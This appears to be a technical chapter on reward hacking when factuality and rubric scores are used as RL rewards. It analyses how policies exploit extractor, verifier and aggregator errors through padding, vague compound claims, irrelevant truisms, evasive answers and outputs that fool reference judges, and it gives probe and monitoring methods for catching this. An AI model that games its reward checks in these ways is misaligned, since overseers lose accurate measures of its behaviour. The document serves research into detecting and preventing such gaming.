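Suppose a bad response contains three false remarks and earns the reward only if the parser cuts off one, the extractor skips another, and the verifier passes the third. If each stage makes its error on 10% of bad responses and the errors are independent, one bad response in 1,000 earns the reward.

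Now suppose that 1% of the bad responses share a vague style that gets past each stage half the time, while each stage's overall error rate stays at 10%. About 2.1 in 1,000 bad responses now get through all three stages, and 59% of those have the vague style. If training makes each response more common in proportion to its chance of getting through, the style accounts for 59% of bad responses after one round and more than 99% after two. Real updates are much smaller, so this would take many steps. Testing each stage separately would show a 10% error rate whether or not some bad responses shared the style.

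*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a natural error that could grow in this way. Its extractor sometimes left a statement with several parts as a single claim, and the verifier then accepted the whole claim on evidence for only some of the parts. A sentence that joins a well-known fact to a falsehood takes advantage of the extractor, the search and the verifier together. Any policy can write such sentences, so the error is probably exploitable, but the study examined it only in an error analysis and did not train a policy against the pipeline.

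### The scoring rule decides which error pays

The same mistake can change the score a lot under one aggregation rule and not at all under another. The table starts from the response with 14 supported claims out of 20 and changes one thing at a time.

| Single error | Ratio of supported claims | Count of supported claims | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 14 | 0 |
| Extractor drops an unsupported claim | 0.74 | 14 | 0 |
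| Verifier passes an unsupported claim | 0.75 | 15 | 0 |
| Extractor adds a trivial true claim | 0.71 | 15 | 0 |
| Extractor drops a supported claim | 0.68 | 13 | 0 |

With a ratio, hiding a false claim from the extractor pays almost as well as getting it past the verifier. With a count, hiding it pays nothing, but trivia and repetition do. (In the full example, where the extractor lost five claims and the verifier passed a false one, the count would be 14. That is the correct number, because the lost true claim and the accepted false one cancel.)

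An all-or-nothing rule gives 1 to a response with no detected errors and 0 to any other. Under this rule, no single mistake helps this response, since five false claims remain, but one mistake is enough to raise a response with only one false claim from 0 to 1. The rule also penalizes long responses. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a flawless response with 14 claims fails 25% of the time, and one with 50 claims fails 64% of the time. The policy can avoid such failures by writing less. Hu and colleagues had a similar concern that scoring a text by its weakest claim makes the result sensitive to a single verifier error, so they used a harmonic mean instead.

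### What happened when factuality scores became rewards

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward that combines precision, detail and relevance, using several weightings of the three terms. They tested the trained models on six sets of factual questions. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

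| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision and the least popular answers. The policy learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a policy in an early experiment said he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The extractor and verifier could have handled every one of those claims correctly, because the problem was in the aggregator, which had no term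 for relevance.

The table shows that rewarding precision doesn't always teach the policy to write short, safe answers, contrary to the usual account. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn of that outcome, and their supervised fine-tuning on the most precise answers cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. But reinforcement learning on precision alone raised the number to 30.0, and the only harm that showed was a lower win rate. Their main model gives the detail term a weight of zero. Rewarding precision and relevance raised its precision by 23.1 points and its number of supported claims by 23%.

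It's hard to say how much of that gain is real, because the test also used VeriScore, although with different models for extraction and verification. If both versions skip the same kinds of false claim, a policy that shifts its errors toward those kinds will look more precise on the test too. The win rate doesn't depend on VeriScore, but it measures general helpfulness rather than accuracy.

Li and colleagues saw a clearer loss when they used FActScore as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. On one benchmark, precision rose from 0.53 to 0.65, while recall, measured against a target of 32 supported facts, fell from 0.50 to 0.47. On two other benchmarks, a judge preferred the trained model's answers about 30% of the time. A model trained with their own checklist-based reward reached a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.66 on the first benchmark, and the judge preferred its answers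 in 79% and 67% of comparisons on the other two.

### A binary reward without claim extraction

Another approach is to remove the extractor. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a language model the whole response and a set of retrieved passages, and ask whether the response contradicts the passages. The reward is 0 if the model finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. They compare this binary reward with a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B.

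| | Original model | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (general answer quality) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

For long answers, the two rewards reduced errors by similar amounts, but the VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points and the binary reward lowered it by less than one. After binary training, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy had mostly removed false claims. On short questions, the policy learned to answer "I don't know", which the binary reward counts as error-free. It gave that answer to 55% of the questions in one test, and its accuracy on the rest rose from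 22% to 40%.

Unlike VeriScore, the binary reward has no extractor, checks for contradictions instead of support, and gives no partial credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried to separate these changes. A 0-to-10 rating by the same verifier also needs no extractor, but the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. VeriScore with a pass mark of 0.5 is binary, but it also led to worse answers. When VeriScore counted claims that no source contradicted, the policy wrote true but less relevant statements. So neither removing the extractor nor making the reward binary seems to be enough by itself. The pass mark of 0.5 weakens the second test, though, because it lets through a response with half of its claims unsupported. The VeriScore reward in the main comparison also appears to lack the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needed, so the results don't show that a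 binary reward beats theirs.

The binary reward also has errors that favour the model. The pipeline searches only a small set of web pages that the team saved in advance for each prompt. A false statement about something those pages don't cover cannot contradict them, so the reward doesn't penalise it. Very short answers were also a problem, and limiting them required a strong enough KL penalty.

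### Tracing an error to its stage

A team can find out which stage is responsible for errors before it trains anything. The first step is to list every stage, including easily overlooked ones such as the rule that cuts off long responses or the default verdict when a search finds nothing. Small choices like these can have large effects. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which changing only how the final answer was extracted moved scores on a maths benchmark by up to 10 points.

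Next, the team lists the errors each stage can make and whether each one raises or lowers the score under the aggregation rule in use. An empty search result lowers the score if the verifier requires support, but raises it if the verifier checks for contradictions. A dropped claim can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the claim was true. Errors that raise the score deserve attention first, even if they are rare.

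The team then takes a sample of outputs whose claims people have checked, introduces known errors into one stage at a time, and records how far the final score moves. It can also repair existing errors. *VetScore* (2026), a fact-checking pipeline for veterinary answers, provides a small example of such repairs. Its developers inspected 120 segments of text and found faults in the extracted claims for 11 of them (9%). They corrected those claims by hand and reran the rest of the pipeline. The score changed by 0.07 on average for the 11 segments and by 0.006 over all 120. That error is negligible for grading finished models, though not necessarily for training.

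The last step is to compare these effects with the whole pipeline's error, measured against the human labels. In the 20-claim example, the extractor's errors alone make the score 0.17 too high. If the verifier passes half of the unsupported claims, the same rate as before, its errors alone would give a score of 17/20, which is 0.15 too high. Together they add 0.23, less than the sum of 0.32, because the verifier cannot pass a claim that the extractor has already dropped. Fixing the extractor would remove only 0.08 of the error, since the verifier would then receive four more false claims and pass two of them. If the combined error is larger than the sum, mistakes at one stage are probably causing new ones at the next, and the team should test those two stages together.

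## Measuring extractor error before and during training

Before training, a team can measure the error of a whole pipeline by writing test outputs, or probes, of known quality. The set should include ordinary answers, but also padded, empty, wrongly formatted and self-contradictory ones, since training will push the policy towards unusual answers.

### Selection error and the signed gap

Here are six possible probes for the Longwood House question. The true reward is the designer's own judgement, and the pipeline's score is the fraction of extracted claims that the evidence supports.

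| Probe | True reward | Pipeline's score |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct facts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The same facts without the expected tags | 1.0 | 0 |
| The same facts and a dozen truisms | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| One correct fact | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| The same facts, but with two different years of death | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The *selection error* is the probability that the pipeline scores the worse of two outputs higher. It is calculated from all pairs of probes with different true rewards. Each pair counts as 1 if the worse probe scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 otherwise, and the selection error is the average. Of the 14 such pairs here, the worse probe scores higher in three and ties in four, so the selection error is 5/14, or 0.36. A perfect pipeline would have a selection error of 0, and choosing at random would give 0.5 on average.

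The *signed gap* is the average of the pipeline's score minus the true reward. A pipeline with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic. The gap here is only +0.06 because the full point lost on the untagged answer offsets much of the credit that three other probes gain. Repairing the parser so that the untagged answer scored 1.0 would lower the selection error to 0.18 but raise the gap to +0.23. Both numbers are therefore worth computing for each kind of probe as well as for the whole set.

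For GRPO, the selection error matters more than the gap. A pipeline that lowers every output's score by 0.3 has a large gap but leaves the advantages unchanged. Both numbers also depend on the mix of probes. Almost any pipeline has a low selection error on a set full of empty answers, so a team comparing two extractors should use the same set for both.

### Probes for maths checkers

For short answers, a program can write the probes. In the audit of four maths checkers described earlier, Xin applied 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers and got 307,420 verdicts without any labelling. Some rules keep the meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so a checker that rejects the result has made a false negative. Others change the meaning, for example by adding one to the answer, so a checker that accepts the result has made a false positive.

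The extractor's settings mattered as much as the choice of library. Two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, accepted 79.9% and 53.8% of the correct rewrites and disagreed on about half of the individual cases. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the default configuration, so a little cleaning code would probably remove most of them.

An audit should also count the cases in which a checker crashes or runs out of time. One checker accepted every correct rewrite it judged but returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. Another judged every correct rewrite and wrongly rejected 4.8%. In training, both failures would usually appear as a reward of zero, but fixing the first requires a better parser, while fixing the second requires better matching rules. Counting crashes as rejections can also make a checker look safer than it is. If it crashes on every wrong answer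 of some kind, its measured false-positive rate for that kind is 0%.

Averages can hide a systematic error even in a large audit. The checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 accepted 16.0% of all answers that were off by one, but it accepted none of them when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or higher.

Xin trained no model, and real outputs don't contain these rewrites in the same proportions, so the audit can show where a checker fails but can't predict how often a policy will run into those failures. Testing checkers on real outputs helps estimate that frequency. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) first inspected a small sample by hand for five checkers, and dropped one that lost exponents during parsing and another that sometimes hung. It then ran the other three on outputs from the model and found higher rates of both false positives and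 false negatives in two of them than in the third.

### An experiment with an exact true reward

Probes are useful only if their results predict something about training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using a task where a program can compute the true reward of every output.

In this task, a gate is a list of rules that allows or blocks requests from an AI agent. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains passwords, giving 124,416 possible requests. The policy receives a request, the rules and the gate's decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. An extractor then lists the features that the explanation cites.

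Since a computer can run through every possible request, it can work out which features really matter. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. Let *E* be the cited features, *M* a minimal sufficient set and *U* all the features that occur in any such set. Then

P = |E ∩ U| / |E|,  R = the largest value of |E ∩ M| / |M|,  true reward = 2PR/(P + R),

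minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which only three mattered. It had P = 0.375 and R = 1, and so a true reward of 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven faulty verifiers, each with one fault:

- The outcome-only verifier checks that the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
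- The sufficiency verifier rewards a cited set that fixes the decision, however many needless features it contains.
- The recall-only verifier uses R and drops P.
- The noisy verifier has an extractor that flips each feature between "cited" and "not cited" with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- The coarse verifier can't tell related features apart.
- The outdated verifier lacks one of the gate's rules.
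- In the last one, a language model replaces the extractor.

Two audits tested the verifiers with six kinds of probe: a faithful explanation, half of one, one that cites every feature, the bare decision, a wrong decision, and one that cites only irrelevant features. One audit used a single gate, and the other used gates from the training distribution. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.731 on unseen gates after initial fine-tuning. It was then trained for 150 steps against each verifier. Where the last column has two values, they come from two runs.

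| Verifier | Selection error, single gate | Selection error, training gates | Signed gap, training gates | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.043 | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
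| Noisy, 30% | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | not tested | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its explanations, because an explanation that cites everything always determines the decision and so gets a full score. In the first run, the proxy reward on unseen gates ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only verifier had the same weakness, and its proxy reward ended at 0.974 against a true reward of 0.692.

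The outcome-only verifier failed in another way. Almost every output stated the right decision, so all the outputs in a group got the same score, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Extraction noise at 5% did little harm, but at 15% and 30% the policy ended below its starting point. With ten features, a 15% flip rate changes the extracted list for about 80% of outputs. Arunkumar and colleagues call the decline dilution rather than hacking, because the policy didn't learn to pad. But 15% noise lowered true reward by 0.19 and 0.22 compared with exact training, about as much as the sufficiency verifier did. This suggests that random errors do more than slow learning. The optimiser also seems to matter, because the same noise drove true reward down to 0.083 under earlier settings that didn't cap the size of updates.

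The other three verifiers did little or no harm. The outdated one eventually scored outputs more than 0.3 too low but still ranked them nearly correctly. The audit had found little error in the language model's rankings, but the team informally expected hacking because the model gave 0.884 to outputs worth 0.731 at the start of training. The policy trained against it ended up performing as well as one from exact training, though in a single run.

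### What replicated and what didn't

Arunkumar and colleagues condensed these results into a rule. If *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of steps on which the outputs in a group got different scores, then

loss of true reward ≈ β × s × u,

with β = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the real loss was 0.20. But they fitted the rule to runs that had already finished, so the close match says little about new ones.

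They then rebuilt the experiment in different software and varied the model, the initial fine-tuning, the numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters. The sufficiency verifier lowered true reward in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the policy again padded its output. The recall-only verifier lowered true reward more than the sufficiency verifier did, while the coarse and outdated verifiers again had little effect. The proxy reward overstated the true reward by a similar amount each time, between 0.14 and 0.31.

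The size of the loss did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier had caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original setup, but in the new runs the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096. In the first new run, the rule had predicted a loss of 0.31 and the result was 0.084. Noise at 5%, 15% and 30% now caused losses of only 0.024, 0.018 and 0.071, so the heavy loss at 15% may have been peculiar to the first setup. The team tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and longer training, but none accounted for it. The policy's starting skill did affect the loss, which was 0.017 with a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini and 0.087 with a better-prepared version.

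The audit gave similar figures on 14 real access-control policies from public sources, with a selection error of 0.488 for the outcome-only verifier and 0.165 for the sufficiency verifier. But the task was so easy that even training on the exact reward improved the model little, and no verifier did measurable damage.

So a team can use the audit to learn what kind of failure to expect, but not to predict how much true reward will be lost. Even the evidence for predicting the kind of failure comes from one family of tasks and models of about four billion parameters. The audit also finds only the weaknesses its probes were chosen to test. The sufficiency verifier would have looked much better if the probe set hadn't included an explanation that cited everything.

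### Accuracy on fixed text doesn't rank extractors as rewards

A small experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared three extractors, first for measurement and then as rewards. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 500 solutions, and a language model identified the final answer in each. One extractor took the last number in the text, a lenient one accepted the right number anywhere in the solution, and a strict one read only the text inside an answer tag. The experimenter then trained the Qwen model on 100 problems with each extractor as the reward, and a language model judged the results.

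| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Judged accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.32 |
| Lenient | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.46 |
| Answer tag | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 0.48 |

The extractor with the best F1 produced the worst model, which scored below the untrained model's 0.46. However, the experiment used one seed and 50 test questions, so the gap between 0.32 and 0.48 is only eight questions and could be due to chance. The ranking also changed with the way the model produced its answers. The judged accuracies come from the model's most probable answer to each question. When the experimenter sampled answers at random and scored them by the last number, the lenient extractor's model came first with 0.343 and the tag extractor's came last with 0.282. The experiment can't show which extractor is the best reward, but it gives a reason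 to be wary of choosing one by F1.

One reason to expect this is that F1 treats false positives and false negatives alike, although a policy can often learn to avoid false negatives. For example, the tag extractor missed most correct answers because the untrained model often omitted the tag, which a policy can quickly learn to include.

Larger studies also suggest that higher accuracy on fixed answers doesn't always produce a better policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better policies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in reinforcement learning. However,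 in another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less pushed a policy below its starting point, while judges at 92% or more improved it. A test on fixed text can therefore rule out a bad extractor, but it can't show which of several good ones is best for training.

### What to log during training

The GSM8K experiment also included a run that rewarded only the answer's format. The reward rose from 0.438 to a perfect 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The reward curve alone would not have shown the drop in accuracy, so a team needs a second score that training doesn't use.

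The simplest method is to have the current policy answer a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, score the answers with both the pipeline and a reference scorer, and track how the gap between the two scores changes. A constant gap may be harmless, as it was with the outdated verifier, but a gap that keeps growing in the policy's favour suggests that the policy is exploiting an error. If the policy writes several answers per prompt, the team can also compute the selection error within each group, using the reference score in place of the true reward, which is closer to what GRPO uses.

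How often to check depends on how quickly problems develop. In the format run, accuracy had dropped to 0.060 by step 20. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that planted eight biases in a judge, in which policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps. Checking every 20 or 25 steps would catch most such changes early, but checking every 500 steps would be too late.

The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across answers. With 100 independent answers at each of two checkpoints, the change in the average gap has a standard error of about 0.04, so a real increase of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 400 answers at each checkpoint, the standard error is about 0.02, and the same increase starts to become detectable.

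Some useful signals, such as the share of outputs the pipeline can't parse, don't require a reference scorer. In the GSM8K run with the lenient reward, the share of answers in the proper tag fell from 39% to 6%, while accuracy measured by the last number in each output rose from 0.258 to 0.335. A reference scorer that relied on the tag would have shown accuracy collapsing while the policy was improving.

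Length and the number of extracted items are also worth logging as separate curves, because padding may not show up in length. In the two original sufficiency runs, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while the explanations became slightly shorter.

Logging the parts of a reference score separately also helps. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padded model on five of the real access-control policies, it had the highest combined score of all the models, 0.779, although its precision of 0.702 was practically the lowest. It cited almost everything, so its recall was 0.965, high enough to outweigh the low precision.

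### The share of new credits that are wrong

For rubrics, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific signal than the gap in total scores. At each checkpoint they looked only at the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited, and asked how many of these credits were wrong. Let *N* be 1 if the verifier credits a criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and let *J* be 1 if all three judges on a reference panel reject it. With *w* as the criterion's weight in the rubric,

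exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

where the sums run over all criteria and test prompts. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Because one dissenting judge is enough to clear a credit, the rate is probably an underestimate.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. On outputs from the untrained policy, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92.1%. They computed the exploitation rate every 25 training steps on 300 prompts per field.

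| Verifier | Field | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak verifier, the proxy reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in medicine. Each configuration had only one training run, so it's unclear how much the figures would vary across runs.

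The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that are wrong, so it can rise even as the number of wrong credits falls, if new credits become rare. Suppose the verifier grants 100 new credits early in training, of which 39 are wrong, and 40 later on, of which 26 are wrong. The rate rises from 39% to 65%. A team should therefore log the number of wrong credits next to the rate. In these experiments the number grew as well, and the panel's score had stopped improving, so exploitation is the more likely explanation.

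Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the output met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the output did not state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the topic. The mix was nearly the same for both verifiers and throughout training, although the weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes. A team can also use these categories before training by writing a probe for each one.

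Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the same study also uses a cheaper measure that needs only the policy. The team puts the rubric into the policy's prompt, samples ten answers, and computes how probable each answer is with and without the rubric. The average difference in log-probability per token, called the self-internalization gap, approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The proxy reward, by contrast, was highest at or near the end of every run.

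### When the rubric is at fault

A reference panel that uses the same rubric as the training verifier can find the verifier's mistakes but not the rubric's. To look for mistakes in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the policy trained under the strong verifier with the original model, first with the medical rubrics and then without them. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

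On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to correctness or to things it should avoid. The share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Listing every way a medical answer can be wrong or bloated is much harder than listing the facts and disclaimers it should contain.

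The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the study didn't train a policy on reweighted rubrics. Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to about one. But no verifier can apply a criterion that the rubric lacks, so monitoring should include a comparison without the rubric from the start. The self-internalization gap can't replace that comparison, because the gap also measures progress towards the rubric.

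### Warning signs and next checks

Each sign below may indicate that the policy is exploiting an extractor error, but it can also have a harmless cause. The check in the last column is meant to distinguish between the two.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises while the reference score stalls or falls | The policy exploits a false positive | Look at the outputs with the largest gap and rerun them stage by stage |
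| A larger share of new credits is wrong | Exploitation, or few honest gains left | Compare the number of wrong credits and the trend in the reference score |
| More outputs fail to parse | New format, cut-off text, crashes or time-outs | Score these outputs with another parser and find out what default reward they get |
| More items per output at the same length | Padding, or an extractor that splits claims more finely | Check a sample for trivial, repeated and irrelevant items |
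| Fewer items per output at the same length | Vaguer text, or claims that the extractor misses | Measure separately how many true and false claims the extractor loses |
| Outputs become very short | The verifier accepts nearly empty answers, or the policy has stopped padding | Run the empty probes again and compare the number of correct claims |
| Outputs grow longer as the reward rises | The rubric rewards inclusion and ignores errors | Compare with the original model without the rubric |
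| Most groups have identical scores | The policy has solved the task, or the reward has hit its ceiling | Check whether the reference score still differs within these groups |

### When the reference score is fooled

This method can fail because a policy can learn to write text that fools the reference scorer too. Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't, using a separate "gold" judge as the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every model size. With the reasoning judges, the policy's outputs also fooled the gold judge and reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark.

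A team that watches the gap between proxy and reference scores will see it grow when the policy exploits errors that only the training judge makes, and someone can stop the run. Errors that both scorers share are worse, because the two scores rise together and the run looks like a success. A small gap is therefore good evidence only against errors that the two scorers don't share.

A reference from another company or model family may help, and Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel that drew on three. But they don't rule out that the panel's members share blind spots with the verifiers they were checking. The members also agreed imperfectly with human experts, scoring between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point version of F1, roughly as well as human graders agree with each other. It is safer to add a different kind of reference, such as questions with exact answers or human labels on a small sample.

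The optimiser's curse applies to checkpoints as well as to outputs. If a team uses the reference score to pick the best of several checkpoints, the winner's score will tend to be too high, even if the policy never trained against that score. The team should score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts, preferably with a scorer that had no part in choosing it.

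## Limiting how far the policy moves with a KL penalty

A policy exploits an extractor error by learning to write the text that triggers it more frequently. A KL penalty can limit this by penalizing departures from the original model's text. The penalty works well against strange text that the original model would almost never write, but is much less effective against errors that the original model already triggers now and then.

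### The penalised objective and its optimum

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model before training, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *y* to a prompt. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference model opens 10% of its outputs with "Certainly", and the policy opens half of them that way but otherwise writes the same text. The divergence is then 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or 0.51 nats.

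Training with a penalty maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

so β is the price of one nat in units of reward. To find the best policy, take the derivative with respect to each probability π(y), keep the sum of the probabilities at 1, and set the result to zero. This gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) puts it in its own derivation, the optimum is the starting model with an exponential tilt towards reward.

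On the hard prompt from earlier, with a reward of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for all others, the formula gives these optimal policies:

| β | Good and rewarded | Bad and rewarded | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.9% | 0.98% | 0 |
| 1 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.03 nats |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 6.1% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.1 | 66% | 34% | 3.5 nats |

About a third of the rewarded outputs are bad in every row, because training multiplies the probability of outputs with the same reward by the same factor. Raising β here therefore reduces bad outputs and good ones in the same proportion.

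When errors are random, the KL penalty can make their effect worse. They shrink the expected difference in reward between a good and a bad output from 1 to Youden's index *J*, so the odds of a good output grow by a factor of exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). If 2% of outputs are good at the start and β is 0.1, a perfect verifier takes the policy to 99.8% good outputs, but a verifier with *J* = 0.4 takes it to 53%. Longer training won't close that gap, because 53% is the optimum under the penalty. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a KL penalty in which random flips lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from the setup, which didn't cap the size of updates.

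The formula describes the best possible policy, but training may not reach it. When β is small, a policy that repeats one accepted output gets nearly the full reward, and a neural network can learn to do that more easily than it can learn the exact mixture in the formula. For this reason, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β leads to collapse onto ever fewer outputs, though it calls the prediction qualitative. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL term opposes but doesn't remove. On the hard prompt, a collapsed policy's outputs would be either all good or all bad, and the 66:34 mixture would at best give the odds of each.

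### When an error earns more than an honest answer

Many pipelines give partial credit, which means a bad output can score higher than a good one. Suppose the good outputs on the hard prompt earn 0.8, because the extractor misreads one of five claims, while the bad ones earn 1. The odds of a bad output over a good one then grow by a factor of exp(0.2/β).

| β | Good and rewarded | Bad and rewarded | Bad share of rewarded outputs |
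|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 2.6% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 6.4% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 42% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 79% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 96.6% | 97% |

As β falls, the share of good outputs rises to about 32%, near β = 0.17, and then drops almost back to where it started, while the proxy reward keeps rising. A penalty of the right size helps a lot in this case, but finding that size requires a score that separates good outputs from bad ones.

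### Frequent patterns are cheap

If the reference model produces some pattern with probability *p*, a policy can produce it every time with a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the reference. It does this by keeping the outputs that contain the pattern, in their old proportions, and dropping the rest. The divergence grows only logarithmically as the pattern gets rarer. It is 2.3 nats for a pattern in one output out of ten, 6.9 for one in a thousand, and 13.8 for one in a million. If the pattern raises the reward from 0 to 1, always using it gives a higher penalized reward than never using it whenever β is below 1/log(1/p), which is 0.14 for the one-in-a-thousand pattern.

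The common phrase "Reason step by" led to a collapse in the planted-error experiments, and using it in every output would have added only about 2.1 nats of KL divergence.

A KL penalty is a good defence against gibberish found by an outside search, because the reference model would almost never write it, but a poor defence against habits the model already has. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model of the time, would overrate. The best one they found had a probability of about e^(−1340) under Llama 2-chat. A policy that used it in only 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

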